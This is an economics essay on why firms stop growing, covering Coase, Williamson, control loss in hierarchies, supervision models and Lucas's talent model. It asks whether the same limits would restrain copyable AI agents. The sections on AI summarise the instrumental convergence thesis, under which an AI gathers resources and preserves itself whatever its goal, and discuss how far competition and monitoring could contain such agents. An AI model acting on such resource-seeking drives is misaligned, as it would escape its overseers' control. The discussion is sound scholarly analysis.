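# Why firms do not grow without limit, and whether the same limits would hold for AI agents

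## The question and the kinds of limit

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the British economist Ronald Coase asked why one big firm does not carry out all production. His question belongs to the theory of the firm, the branch of economics that tries to explain why firms exist and what determines their size. Economists have since given several answers, and they disagree about the kind of limit as well as its cause. Some think there is a limit to how large a firm can get, others to how fast it can grow or how long it can last, and others think no such limit is needed to explain the sizes of actual firms.

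Coase had just argued that using a market has costs, because somebody has to find out the prices, bargain and draw up a contract. Economists now call these transaction costs, and they include the cost of enforcing the contract. A firm avoids some of them because an employee signs one contract and then follows instructions. Coase therefore had to explain why management, if it is cheaper than the market for some work, isn't cheaper for all work. The American economist Frank Knight, whom Coase quotes, was concerned with monopoly. A firm that takes over its rivals can raise its prices, and Knight thought this gave firms a constant incentive to keep expanding. He reasoned that some force about as strong had to work against it, or no competition would be left. Knight doubted that general principles could explain how a firm's efficiency depends on its size, but Coase thought they could.

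### What a firm is and how to measure it

Coase defines a firm as the set of relationships in which somebody directs people and materials. A workman in a firm moves from one department to another because his employer tells him to, not because the pay there went up. A firm grows whenever its managers take over a transaction that could have taken place on a market. A carmaker that starts to make its own seats has grown in this sense, even if it sells no more cars than before. People who work under one roof do not necessarily form a firm. Coase mentions the Lancashire cotton industry, where a weaver could rent power and floor space, get looms and yarn on credit, and still be in business for himself.

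Statisticians need a boundary that is easier to find. *Limits of Firm Size* (Canbäck, 1997), a survey of the literature, lists four in use. The narrowest treats each self-contained division of a company as a firm. The usual one is ownership. A wider one includes a network such as the franchisees of McDonald's, and the widest includes every supplier and partner in the company's sphere of influence. The choice can greatly change a firm's measured size. Toyota at that time employed around 110,000 people directly and had about a million in its sphere of influence. Canbäck uses ownership, as do most observers outside universities.

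The common measures of a firm's size are its number of employees, sales (also called revenue or turnover), assets and value added. Value added is the firm's sales minus what it paid other firms for goods, so it measures the work that the firm's own people and machines did.

These measures can give very different results. Vitol, a Geneva company that trades oil and other energy, had a turnover of $343 billion in 2025, according to *Statement from Russell Hardy, CEO, Vitol* (Hardy, 2026). That is nearly half the $713 billion in revenue that the American retailer Walmart (2026) reports for its latest financial year. But Vitol had 3,311 employees in 2022, according to The Star's *Oil trader Vitol doubles average pay on record US$15bil profit* (2023), roughly one six-hundredth of Walmart's approximately 2.1 million.

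This is because Vitol buys cargoes and resells them. Its turnover includes the full price of each cargo, although most of that money goes to whoever sold Vitol the oil. Its profit in 2025 was around $4.2 billion (Harvey, 2026, *Vitol paid out $5.9 billion to shareholders in 2025, filings show*), or a little over one cent per dollar of turnover. Canbäck calls revenue "fairly useless" as a measure for this reason. When he wrote, four of the world's five largest companies by revenue were Japanese trading houses. He would prefer to use value added, but companies seldom publish it, so he uses employees and assets instead.

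The right measure of a firm's size depends on the limit being considered. Canbäck concluded that the number of employees managers can effectively direct limits firms' growth. Under that kind of limit, a company could still multiply its sales or machines, as long as it didn't add many more people.

Amazon is the largest company today by revenue, at $716.9 billion, just ahead of Walmart (Fortune, 2026). The 500 companies in Fortune's ranking took in $43.1 trillion in 2025 and employ 70.2 million people. Fortune notes that their revenue equals more than a third of the world's GDP, but this comparison overstates their share of the economy, because GDP counts only value added, while revenue includes the full price of the same barrel of oil each time somebody resells it. Headcount is a safer guide to how close the economy is to being one big firm. The 500 companies together employ roughly one in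 fifty of the world's workers, and Walmart, among the largest employers anywhere, employs fewer than one in a thousand.

### Large plants and large companies

A firm has economies of scale when its cost per unit falls as it grows, and diseconomies of scale when that cost rises. The table gives invented figures for a cement company.

| Output (thousand tonnes a year) | Production cost per tonne, one plant | Production cost per tonne, as many plants as pay | Management cost per tonne | Total per tonne, as many plants as pay |
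|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50 | $50 | $4 | $54 |
| 200 | $40 | $40 | $3 | $43 |
| 400 | $48 | $40 | $3 | $43 |
| 800 | $70 | $40 | $5 | $45 |
| 1,600 | $110 | $40 | $9 | $49 |

A single cement plant has its lowest cost per tonne at an output of 200,000 tonnes. Below that, expensive kilns stand partly idle. Above it, trucks have to bring limestone from farther away and carry cement to more distant customers, and the site gets crowded. These are technical diseconomies, and the company can easily avoid them by building a second plant just like the first. Eight plants of the best size can make 1.6 million tonnes at the same $40 per tonne as one plant making 200,000.

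The company cannot limit management cost in the same way. Somebody has to decide what each plant makes, judge its manager and settle disputes between plants. If the company opens a second head office, somebody has to direct both. Cost per tonne falls at first, because one manager's salary is spread over more cement, but in this example it later rises. Economists of Coase's day called such a rise "diminishing returns to management", and it is the managerial kind of diseconomy.

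A small rise in average cost can hide a larger rise in the cost of added output. When the company grows from 400,000 to 800,000 tonnes, its average cost rises only from $43 to $45 a tonne, but its total cost rises from $17.2 million to $36 million, so the added tonnes cost an average of $47 each. If cement sells at $44, the company goes from making a dollar a tonne to losing one. Its owners would do well to stop at the smaller size or split the company in two.

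Coase pointed out that a company can also keep growing by adding new products. Economists had often argued that a firm stops growing when the cost of making more of its product starts to rise, but most firms can make something else. He imagined a town with different industries arranged in rings around it. As an entrepreneur expands within one ring, the work spreads out and becomes harder to organise, until at some point it is cheaper to grow by taking on a different product nearby than by making more of the old one.

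The difficulty of directing the whole firm is therefore the main remaining candidate for an internal limit, which is why the debate has been about management for most of a century. Technical diseconomies almost certainly exist, but it is much less certain that management cost per unit rises in actual companies as it does in the table.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Management costs that rise as a firm grows would limit its size, since past some point each addition costs more than it brings in. Coase and the American economist Oliver Williamson, who built on Coase's work, held views of this sort. They argued that a firm stops growing when organising one more transaction inside the firm costs as much as leaving it to the market.

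The economist Edith Penrose argued in 1959 that no size was too large in itself, but that a firm could grow only so fast in any one period, because its experienced managers can absorb only so many newcomers at a time. The physicist Geoffrey West and his co-authors have argued that listed companies disappear at a steady rate however old they are. This limits lifespan only in a loose sense, since a company could reach any age but is unlikely to last very long. Some economists think no internal limit is needed to explain why small firms and giants exist together. They follow the French engineer Robert Gibrat, who proposed in 1931 that a firm's percentage growth does not depend on its size, and they attribute the mixture to accumulated luck.

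Evidence for one of these claims can easily look like evidence for another. For example, the scarcity of giant firms does not prove that large firms work badly. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees grows by 10 per cent a year. It would need about eighty years to reach Walmart's 2.1 million employees. If it also had a 7 per cent risk of ceasing to exist each year, its chance of lasting that long would be about 3 in 1,000. An economy of such firms would contain hardly any giants, even though none of them ever became too large to run.

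Canbäck reports in his survey that the 117 largest American industrial firms had the same share of their sector in 1960 as in 1931, about 45 per cent, and he calculated the same share for 1994. He argues that if size had no disadvantages, the largest firms would have absorbed the rest by now. But if every industry had one best size of firm, a growing economy would have produced more and more firms of that size. Instead, as the economist Robert Lucas observed, existing firms meet most changes in demand by growing or shrinking. Canbäck thinks the steady shares make disadvantages of size likely. They do suggest that something holds large firms back, but his figures don't show whether it is the cost of management, slow growth, failure, rivals or the law.

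### Why the question arises for AI

People who study the risks of AI also care about this question, because of an argument that a capable machine would seek resources whatever its goal, with few exceptions. The computer scientist Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted the tendency. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. More energy, matter and computing time would help it win more games, and nothing in its goal gives it a reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis: agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and survival, because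 these make success more likely for a wide range of goals. Even an agent built to make just 32 paperclips could go on gathering resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, so long as checking had no relevant downside for it. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, found only partial support for the thesis by using decision theory to work out what agents with randomly chosen desires would do. Gallow found a bias towards preserving those desires, as Bostrom had conjectured, and another towards choices that leave less to chance, but neither amounts to a drive to gather resources.

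Firms are the closest observable example of such agents. They have a fairly stable goal, profit, and capital, land and staff help with that goal in nearly every line of business. The people who run firms have been acquiring all three for a very long time, yet no firm has absorbed the economy. Some writers infer that people could keep powerful AI in check too. Whether they are right depends on what stopped the firms. If firms were limited by a shortage of experienced managers, or by employees who wanted something other than what their employer wanted, then a machine that its owner can copy may not face the same obstacle. If rivals limited them, copying the machine would not remove the rivals. Bostrom expects unlimited acquisition from a superintelligence without serious opponents, but he grants that an agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it lacks easy ways to get resources or competes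 with others of similar power. Companies have nearly always faced such competition.

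## Coase and Williamson on where the firm gives way to the market

Coase held that a firm grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as leaving that transaction to the market or to another firm. He expected owners to find this point by trial and error, taking a little more work in-house or giving some up. On his account, even a firm that directs its people very well may stop growing, because the next piece of work would cost it more to direct than to buy.

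### A make-or-buy decision

The table gives invented figures for a bicycle maker that could make or buy each of five parts. Production costs are the same whoever makes the part. The cost of buying is the transaction cost of using an outside supplier. The cost of organising covers the managers' time and the losses from their mistakes. The firm brings the parts in-house in the order the table lists them.

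| Part | Cost of buying it, per year | Cost of organising it inside, per year | Saving from making it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames | $60,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Forks | $60,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Wheels | $60,000 | $45,000 | $15,000 |
| Saddles | $60,000 | $65,000 | −$5,000 |
| Tyres | $60,000 | $90,000 | −$30,000 |

The firm should make its frames, forks and wheels and buy the other two parts, which saves it $85,000 a year compared with buying everything. An owner who looked only at the totals could easily decide to make all five parts, because organising them costs $250,000 and buying them costs $300,000. But that would leave the firm $35,000 worse off than if it had stopped at wheels.

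Coase thought the telephone would tend to make firms larger, because a manager could now direct people who were far away. He added in a footnote that it could also make firms smaller, since it makes dealing with suppliers easier too. If the telephone cut the bicycle maker's organising costs by a fifth, saddles would cost $52,000 to organise, and the firm would start making them. But if it also halved the cost of buying, to $30,000 a part, the firm would buy its saddles and wheels and make only frames and forks.

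Firms often buy from suppliers that do several things themselves. Say the bicycle maker buys leather bags from a company that tans, cuts and sews. If it took over only the sewing, it would have to buy cut leather from the same company, so there would still be a market transaction between them. To eliminate that transaction, it would have to take over the whole company. Suppose the bag company spends $200,000 a year directing its own work, and the bicycle maker, whose managers are already busy, would have to spend $280,000. A merger would save $60,000 in transaction costs but add $80,000 in organising costs, so the firms stay separate. If the bicycle maker needed only $240,000, merging would save $20,000 overall.

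### Why organising costs rise

The bicycle maker stops growing because each part costs more to organise than the one before. Coase gave three reasons to expect something like this. An additional transaction may cost more to organise when the firm already has many. The owner may make worse use of people and materials as the firm grows, for example by leaving a skilled welder in a department that hardly needs one. And the firm may have to pay more for some of what it uses. Some economists of the time argued that capable people would rather run a small business than a department of a large one, so a large firm has to offer them more. Coase mentions reports of small shopkeepers who earned less than their own assistants.

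Coase thought that rising organising costs and misallocated resources were probably what economists meant by diminishing returns to management. He couldn't say whether they mattered more than rising input prices. He expected both to get worse as work spread over more places, tasks became less alike, and prices became more likely to change. A growing firm can hardly avoid these problems, because extra work tends to be of a different kind or in a different place.

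Coase also saw that he could explain why there are many firms only if directing work gets harder, or inputs get more expensive, as a firm grows. If some work were merely expensive to direct in a firm of any size, people would leave that work to the market, but one enormous firm could still direct everything that is cheaper to direct than to buy, and buy the rest from people who work for themselves.

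### The dispute over management before 1937

Alfred Marshall, the leading British economist around 1900, had a different reason for thinking that no firm would take over its industry. He argued that a founder's grandchildren usually lack the founder's energy, and the family firm declines (Bloch and Finch, 2007, *Firms and Industries in Evolutionary Economics*). Marshall accepted that one firm might conceivably take over a large amount of economic activity, but he thought none had yet had the vigour, long life or capital to do so. His argument about family decline became less convincing as salaried managers replaced families, since a company can always hire new managers.

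According to Canbäck, Knight complained in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) that economists often mentioned diminishing returns to management but hardly studied them. Knight's own theory started from uncertainty that nobody can express as odds. Asanuma, in *Economic Analysis of Business Organizations*, explains how this leads to a hierarchy. A worker deals with routine matters and passes anything unexpected to a superior, who does the same, so the hardest judgements reach the person at the top, who could easily run out of time to make them.

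In the 1920s many people in Britain wanted to merge the firms in struggling industries, such as cotton, into larger ones. They called this rationalisation, and often assumed that bigger firms were more efficient. Cristiano (2015), in *Theories of the firm in England before Coase*, shows how several economists resisted that general claim by pointing to the cost of coordination. Austin Robinson of Cambridge wrote in 1931 that management limited a firm's size, though he saw no upper limit to technical efficiency. Philip Sargant Florence, a professor at Birmingham, disagreed because he thought of management as an organisation that can divide up its work as a factory does, and he saw no size at which a firm had to stop growing. They debated this in the *Economic Journal* in 1934. Arnold Plant, who had taught Coase, held a view close to Robinson's. He thought that whoever directed a firm from the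 centre was "still only human", even if the firm could speed up its communications.

In a 1934 article that Coase cites, Nicholas Kaldor argued that a firm's size is limited only in a changing world. A firm can hire more workers and buy more machines, but its ability to coordinate them is fixed. If prices and methods never changed, managers would settle how to do everything and then have almost nothing left to coordinate, so a firm could grow to any size. Coase also linked the limit to change. He thought it probable that the prospect of price changes adds more to the cost of organising inside a firm than to the cost of using the market, but he gave no evidence for this. Williamson later disagreed with Kaldor, and in 1967 built a model in which large firms lose control even in an unchanging world.

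Coase wrote to a friend in 1932 that decreasing returns to managerial ability seemed to limit the size of firms. Cristiano reports that Coase later said this theory "was going nowhere". His 1937 article kept diminishing returns to management but weighed them against the cost of using the market. A firm may therefore still grow as its management gets worse, if using the market would be even worse.

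### Specialised assets and hold-up

Coase did not explain in detail why markets are more expensive for some transactions than for others. Williamson tried to explain this from 1971 onwards. In *The Logic of Economic Organization*, Williamson (1988) starts from two assumptions about people. They can't foresee everything, so no complicated contract covers every eventuality. And some of them will mislead others or break promises when it benefits them, which he calls opportunism. Asanuma points out that opportunism does little harm when many suppliers compete, because a customer who distrusts one can go to another.

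Companies that could choose among many partners before signing a contract often have no good alternative to each other afterwards. Suppose a supplier spends $10 million on dies, the steel tools that press sheet metal into body panels, for one particular car. The dies are worth $2 million for any other use. Once they exist, the carmaker can demand a lower price. The supplier is better off accepting any price that covers its running costs and leaves it a little over $2 million for the dies, so it could lose nearly $8 million. The supplier can also threaten the carmaker, which has an assembly line waiting and nobody else to make the panels. Economists call this hold-up. A supplier that expects it may refuse the contract or buy cheaper tools that suit any customer but do the job less well.

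Asset specificity is Williamson's term for how much value an asset loses when someone else uses it or it is used for something else. The more specialised the asset, the more protection the two sides of a deal need. A contract with extra safeguards is often enough, and he treats a merger as the last resort. A merger helps because someone at headquarters can decide what to do when circumstances change, so the two sides no longer have to bargain each time.

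### Selective intervention

If a merger can put an end to hold-up, it is unclear why firms do not go on merging. Williamson made the difficulty as sharp as he could:

1. A carmaker buys its seat supplier and tells the supplier's managers to carry on exactly as before, with pay that depends on their own unit's profit.
2. As long as headquarters leaves them alone, the merged firm earns what the two firms earned separately.
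3. Headquarters interferes only where this brings a net gain, for example when sales collapse and two separate firms would have spent months renegotiating.
4. The merged firm therefore never does worse than the separate firms, and sometimes it does better.
5. The same reasoning applies to the next merger and to every one after it, until a single firm owns everything.

Williamson calls this policy selective intervention. It is a serious challenge to the idea of diminishing returns to management, because a headquarters with too much to do could interfere less. He thinks the argument fails at the first and third steps.

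Headquarters would have to promise to interfere only for good reason, but it cannot make that promise binding. Williamson compares it to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Suppose Odysseus had told them to loosen the ropes if the ship was in danger and he needed to give orders. If he then shouted that he saw danger, the crew couldn't tell whether he did or just wanted to reach the Sirens. The managers of the seat unit have the same problem when headquarters says an emergency requires it to take over their budget. Two independent firms could take such a dispute to court, but courts will not generally enforce a promise that one part of a firm made to another.

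The pay arrangement in the first step also goes wrong. The managers of the seat unit no longer own its machines, so if their pay depends on this year's profit, they gain by skimping on maintenance. Headquarters now controls the accounts, and it can shift the profit that was supposed to reward the managers to another part of the firm by lowering the price at which the unit "sells" seats internally or charging the unit a larger share of head-office costs. Williamson mentions General Motors, which bought the computer-services company EDS and made an unusual effort to keep incentives there as strong as before. The two quarrelled for a long time, partly over the prices GM proposed for dealings between them, and eventually had to change the arrangement.

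For these reasons, Williamson argues, firms give their managers a weaker stake in results and supervise them more. This stops some of the abuse, but the unit is no longer run as it was when it was independent. Even a small yearly loss can cancel the gain from merging. Suppose a merger saves the carmaker and the seat supplier one $2 million renegotiation every ten years. If weaker incentives cost the seat unit $250,000 in each of the other nine years, the merged firm ends up $250,000 behind. Much of the trouble arises because headquarters and the unit's managers want different things, so it might be smaller in a firm run by AI copies with a single goal.

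This argument does not set a maximum size for a firm. A merger weakens incentives because someone who used to own the results no longer does, whether the buyer employs a hundred people or a hundred thousand. If the two firms depend on each other heavily enough, merging may still be worth it. Merging a bakery with a shipyard would remove an owner's incentive and gain almost nothing, so there would be many firms even if management never got harder with size. But in a 1975 work that Canbäck summarises, Williamson also described problems that do grow with size. Messages get distorted as they pass through more levels, and senior managers become less accountable to shareholders and staff. Employees find it harder to see the purpose of their small part of the work, and the firm pays them more for rank and years of service than for merit.

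### Grossman and Hart on ownership

The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart objected in 1986 that arguments of this kind did not explain what changes when an independent owner becomes an employee. Both act in their own interest, and a customer can audit an independent supplier just as it can audit its own division. As Williamson describes their own answer, no contract covers everything, so someone must have the right to decide what it leaves out. Grossman and Hart define the owner as the person with that right, which a merger transfers from one party to the other.

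This affects what people are willing to invest beforehand. Suppose the head of the seat company could develop a better seat at a cost to herself of $3 million, which would raise the firms' joint profit by $8 million. The carmaker could redesign its assembly line for $5 million, which would also raise joint profit by $8 million. They can't settle in advance how to share the gains. Assume they split them equally if the firms are separate, and the owner gets three quarters if one firm owns the other.

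As separate firms, each expects $4 million from its own project. The seat company goes ahead and the carmaker doesn't, for a net gain of $5 million. If the carmaker buys the seat company, it expects $6 million from its own project and goes ahead, but the head of the seat company now expects only $2 million from hers and drops it. The net gain falls to $3 million. Doing both projects would bring a net gain of $8 million, but no choice of owner would get both done. A merger can still be the better choice if the carmaker's project is valuable enough. If that project cost $7 million and brought in $13 million, the carmaker would go ahead only as the owner, and the net gain would be $6 million, more than the $5 million from separate firms.

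Grossman and Hart get a limit to mergers without assuming any extra bureaucracy, because every acquisition gives one side more reason to invest and the other side less. They also conclude that it matters who buys whom, since the owner should be the firm whose investment counts for more. Williamson thinks who buys whom makes little difference, because a merger weakens everyone's incentives either way. He points out that evidence could decide between the two theories.

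### The charge of tautology

Some economists have objected that Coase's theory cannot be proved wrong. Whether a firm makes its own wheels or buys them, an economist can conclude that it chose the cheaper option. The firm's accounts show neither the cost of organising production nor the cost of using the market. Williamson quotes the complaint that "almost anything can be rationalized by invoking suitably specified transaction costs."

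Coase replied to the charge of tautology in 1988 by jokingly defining a tautology as "a proposition that is clearly right". His 1937 article contains the beginnings of a better answer. He noted that a sales tax falls on transactions between firms but not on the same transactions inside one. A new sales tax should therefore make firms larger, and if firms didn't respond at all, that would count against his theory. The telephone is a poorer test because it lowers the costs of both using the market and organizing work inside a firm, so the theory allows firms to either grow or shrink.

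Williamson accepts more of the criticism. He thinks the theory hardly advanced between 1937 and 1972 because nobody had said which transactions are expensive on a market and why. He proposes describing a transaction by features that an observer can check beforehand: how often it recurs, how uncertain it is and, above all, how specialised its assets are. He predicts that firms will more often own assets themselves when those assets are specialised.

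A study by Thomas Palay, which Williamson describes, comes close to a fair test of Williamson's theory. American railways carried car parts in large, expensive wagons fitted with racks that held the parts in place. Any carmaker could use the wagons, but each rack fitted only one carmaker's parts. The railways owned both at first, but they ran into problems with the racks, and the companies that shipped the parts came to own most of the racks. Williamson considers the wider evidence "broadly corroborative", though he is judging his own theory.

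A case from the car industry is less reassuring. General Motors bought Fisher Body, which made its car bodies, and economists often attribute the purchase to specialised assets. Coase rejected this explanation in the 1930s because A. O. Smith supplied frames to the major carmakers under ordinary contracts. Williamson answers that frames probably required less specialised equipment than bodies did. He calls this a conjecture, and until somebody measures the equipment, it is the kind of after-the-fact adjustment the critics had in mind.

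Even the better evidence, which shows that a carmaker has good reason to own its racks, is about which transactions a firm takes in-house. It does not show how much more it costs to organise one more transaction when the firm already has 100,000 employees. Coase's explanation of why there is more than one firm depends on that cost rising as a firm grows.

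## Loss of control in tall hierarchies

Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) gives a reason to expect organising costs to rise as a firm grows. One manager can direct only so many people, so a growing firm has to add levels of management. At each level some of what the superior wanted gets lost, which Williamson called control loss.

Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass on a text or a drawing in a chain, each working from the previous person's version. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, yet the participants often believed they had passed on everything important. After eighteen people had redrawn an owl, it was a recognisable cat. Orders going down a hierarchy and reports coming up pass through the same kind of chain. The person at the top also has limited time, so she knows less about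 each part of the firm as it grows. Both problems arise even if every employee shares her aims, and he expected them to be worse if employees don't.

### Williamson's model

In the simplest version, every manager has a span of control of s, meaning s direct subordinates, and only the workers at the bottom produce anything. With n levels, including the top manager's, there are sⁿ⁻¹ workers. A fraction a of a superior's intention survives each step down, so a worker produces only aⁿ⁻¹ of what the top manager intended. Workers earn w, and pay rises by a factor b with each level. Each unit of output sells for P and requires r in materials and other costs.

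The table uses invented figures, with s = 5, a = 0.90 and b = 1.3. Each worker earns $50,000 a year and would make goods worth $150,000, after costs other than wages, if no control were lost between the top of the firm and the workers.

| Levels | People in the firm | Share of the intention that reaches workers | Value of output per worker | Pay per worker, including managers' pay | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
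| 6 | 3,906 | 59% | $88,600 | $67,500 | $66 million |
| 7 | 19,531 | 53% | $79,700 | $67,600 | $190 million |
| 8 | 97,656 | 48% | $71,700 | $67,600 | $326 million |
| 9 | 488,281 | 43% | $64,600 | $67,600 | −$1,171 million |

Pay per worker hardly changes, because managers are few compared with the workers they direct. Goubko and Mishin's *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms* describes an earlier model by M. Beckmann, who concluded in 1960 from a similar result that managers' wages cannot limit a firm's size. Williamson's firm stops growing instead because the value of each worker's output falls by a tenth with every level, and at nine levels it no longer covers pay per worker.

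A formula gives the best number of levels directly. Output is (as)ⁿ⁻¹, and the wage bill is almost exactly w·sⁿ/(s − b), so:

profit = (P − r)·(as)ⁿ⁻¹ − w·sⁿ/(s − b)

Profit is highest where a small increase in n would add as much to wages as to revenue:

(P − r)·(as)ⁿ⁻¹·ln(as) = w·sⁿ·ln s/(s − b)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Solving for n gives:

n = 1 + ln[ (w/(P − r)) · (s/(s − b)) · (ln s/ln(as)) ] / ln a

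With the figures in the table, w/(P − r) is one third and n is about 7.9, which means about 87,000 people. A firm needs a whole number of levels, and the table shows that eight is best.

### How much depends on one number

The best size for a firm depends heavily on a, the share of the intention that survives each level. If a is 85 per cent, the best firm has about 1,200 people. At 90 per cent it has 87,000, at 91 per cent 363,000, and at 95 per cent it has 15.9 levels and 33 billion people, about four times the world's population. As a approaches 1, the limit on size disappears.

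Williamson's model takes a, the share of intention that survives each level, as given. Predicting whether a company should have 87,000 employees or 363,000 would require measuring a to within a percentage point. Without that measurement, an economist can explain a firm of almost any size by choosing a suitable value afterwards. Showing that some control is always lost also doesn't establish that the loss limits a firm's size. A firm that kept 95 per cent at each level would lose more than half of the original intention by the bottom of a sixteen-level hierarchy, but control loss would not be what stopped it growing.

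The model also assumes that the price stays fixed however much the firm sells. In practice, a firm that supplied a large part of its market would have to cut its price to sell more. If this reduced the value of a worker's full output from $150,000 to $100,000, while *a* stayed at 0.90, the best size would fall from 87,000 people to about 180. Weak demand could therefore stop a firm's growth long before loss of control did, but evidence from real firms is needed to tell whether it does.

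A wider span of control would increase the best size for a firm, since a firm of a given size would need fewer levels. A hundred workers need three levels if each manager can direct ten people, and four if each can direct only five. But a manager with ten subordinates has less time for each, so a may fall as s rises. In a second version of Williamson's model, where it does, larger firms have more levels and narrower spans. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, a survey of such models, suspects that this result depends on the formula Williamson chose. A head office could also shorten the chain of command by leaving its units alone, but it would then face the problems of selective intervention.

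### Calvo and Wellisz on supervision

Williamson assumed that a firm loses control at each level. In *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, Calvo and Wellisz (1978) tried to derive this loss from how employees behave, and found that it need not limit the firm's size.

In their model, nobody likes working, and a supervisor divides her time equally among her subordinates. If she catches someone idling, that person loses the pay for the time they didn't work. If she doesn't check, they get full pay. An owner who supervises everybody herself can't expand for long, because each new worker lowers the chance that she is watching any one of them, so they work less and eventually hardly at all.

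She can get round this by hiring supervisors and watching them in the same way. Suppose an owner who works full time can watch ten people, and people watched this closely work 80 per cent of the week. Each produces $80,000 a year and costs $60,000 on average, so she makes $200,000. A supervisor who works 80 per cent of the week can watch eight people just as closely. A team of eight produces $160,000 more than it is paid, and its supervisor costs $60,000, so each team adds $100,000 to her profit.

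| Structure below the owner | Workers | Supervisors | Value of output | Total pay | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers only | 10 | 0 | $0.8 million | $0.6 million | $0.2 million |
| One level of supervisors | 80 | 10 | $6.4 million | $5.4 million | $1.0 million |
| Two levels of supervisors | 640 | 90 | $51.2 million | $43.8 million | $7.4 million |

The owner can keep adding levels, and each one raises profit. Supervisors also idle for a fifth of the week, but the lost time doesn't compound as it does in Williamson's model, because the firm hires enough supervisors to watch everyone equally closely. The workers at the bottom work 80 per cent of the week however many levels are above them. The argument holds as long as the owner earns more by supervising workers than by doing the production work herself. In this example she could make $100,000 on her own, half of what she earns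 from supervising ten people.

Random checks remove one limit on the size of a firm, because a supervisor can keep several people working if none of them knows who will be checked next. If workers could tell when they were being watched, they would work only at those times. To get 80 per cent of a week's work out of one person, a supervisor would have to watch that person for 80 per cent of the week, which would leave too little time to get as much work out of anyone else. The same would apply to the supervisor's own boss, and so on up to the owner, whose limited hours would then limit the size of the firm.

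Later economists tried to restore the limit by changing the assumptions. Mookherjee reports that the result survives when the owner can't observe supervisors' effort and has to judge them by their workers' output or by checking overlapping supervisors against one another. In 1994, Y. Qian assumed that a manager's effort affects output directly, so any manager who works at less than full effort reduces what the workers below produce. Mookherjee finds that this limits the firm when nobody can be made to work the whole week, but objects that Qian never explains what managers contribute besides supervision. Goubko and Mishin read the same article as showing that profit rises with size, which would mean there is no limit.

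In Goubko and Mishin's own model, a manager's pay has to cover the cost of controlling the unit below. The firm has a best size if this cost rises faster than the number of people in the unit, but may have none if it rises more slowly. The studies of managers' pay that they cite suggest that doubling a unit raises its manager's pay by only about 15 to 30 per cent. If pay measures the difficulty of control, as the model assumes, these figures suggest that there is no limit to a firm's size. But pay may also depend on other things, such as what rival firms offer.

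All of this assumes that supervisors report honestly. Jean Tirole pointed out in 1986 that a worker might bribe a supervisor to keep quiet. If a job turns out to be easier than the owner thinks, the worker would like to take it slowly and keep the pay meant for a hard job, and can share the gain with a supervisor who has found out. The owner can prevent this by rewarding the supervisor for reporting it and by giving the worker less to gain from hiding it. If supervisors dislike an uncertain income, the owner has to pay them more to accept it, and the worker tries less hard. These are agency costs, but it's not clear that they grow with the number of levels. Mookherjee describes one model in which collusion limits a firm's size because a large firm is less likely to catch inconsistent reports. In another, collusion doesn't limit size because supervisors' areas overlap. He concludes that economists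 still have no workable model of how supervision and collusion determine a firm's size.

### A simulation in which control collapses

A supervisor can make sure that people work hard without making sure that they do what the owner wanted. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn make this objection to Calvo and Wellisz in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (2015), arguing that control requires directing people's effort as well as enforcing it. They also say that Camacho and White refuted Calvo and Wellisz's result mathematically in 1981, although Mookherjee sets out the proof of that result and accepts it.

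Their own simulation leaves out laziness and dishonesty. A boss gives orders to one subordinate and asks him for information. He obeys and answers as well as he can, but each message may lose some accuracy. The boss's next orders and questions are only as good as the information she has. A poor question gets a less useful answer, which makes her next question worse.

In eight of the ten runs they report, control collapsed suddenly and permanently within 100 rounds of decisions. It collapsed in the other two when they let the simulation run longer. They conclude that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, including one without bosses, whose members still have to keep one another informed. They offer this as a conjecture and say the model "does not prove anything".

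The conclusion depends heavily on how the simulation relates the quality of an answer to the quality of the question. In an earlier version, answer quality fell in proportion to question quality, and control went up and down but never collapsed. This was considered unrealistic, since people in experiments like Bartlett's distort a message more when it makes less sense to them. The later version therefore raises question quality to the power 1.2, which makes bad questions disproportionately harmful. The experiments give some support for a change in this direction, but not for the specific value of 1.2.

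The boss also learns very little except through her questions. The model includes other information, such as cash flow and stock records, but in the program printed with the article this is worth only 0.003 in each round, on a scale where perfect information is 1. A message can lose up to 2 per cent of its accuracy. If the other information were worth 0.02, it would make up for even the largest loss, and control in the program would never collapse. A real company has accounts, a bank balance and customers who complain, though these may still leave large gaps. One author came across a United Nations soil survey in Sierra Leone whose experts had no transport and could do almost no useful work. They were still there two or three years later, and he thinks the budget was probably in perfect order.

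Even if the conjecture is right, it limits how long an organisation lasts more than how large it gets, because control can collapse even between two people. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that monitoring can keep errors in check, so that organisations could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that no amount of monitoring makes a copy more faithful than the original. That is true, but in Williamson's model monitoring only has to catch enough errors to raise *a* from 90 to 95 per cent to put the limit far beyond any possible firm. It is therefore worth measuring how much AI agents lose when they pass messages to one another.

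### Scarce talent and scarce knowledge

In 1978 the economist Robert Lucas built a model in which firm size is limited even if no control is lost between levels. People differ in their talent for managing, and each chooses whether to run a firm or work for somebody else. Each firm has one manager, and doubling its staff and equipment less than doubles its output because the manager has to spread the same attention more thinly.

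Leaving out the equipment, suppose a manager with talent x and n employees produces x·n^0.8. She hires people until one more would add only as much as the wage w:

0.8·x·n^(−0.2) = w, so n = (0.8·x/w)^5

A manager with 10 per cent more talent therefore runs a firm about 60 per cent larger, and one with twice the talent runs a firm 32 times as large. People with little talent for managing earn more as employees. Because talent is unequal, the best size in this model differs from firm to firm, and small firms can exist alongside very large ones.

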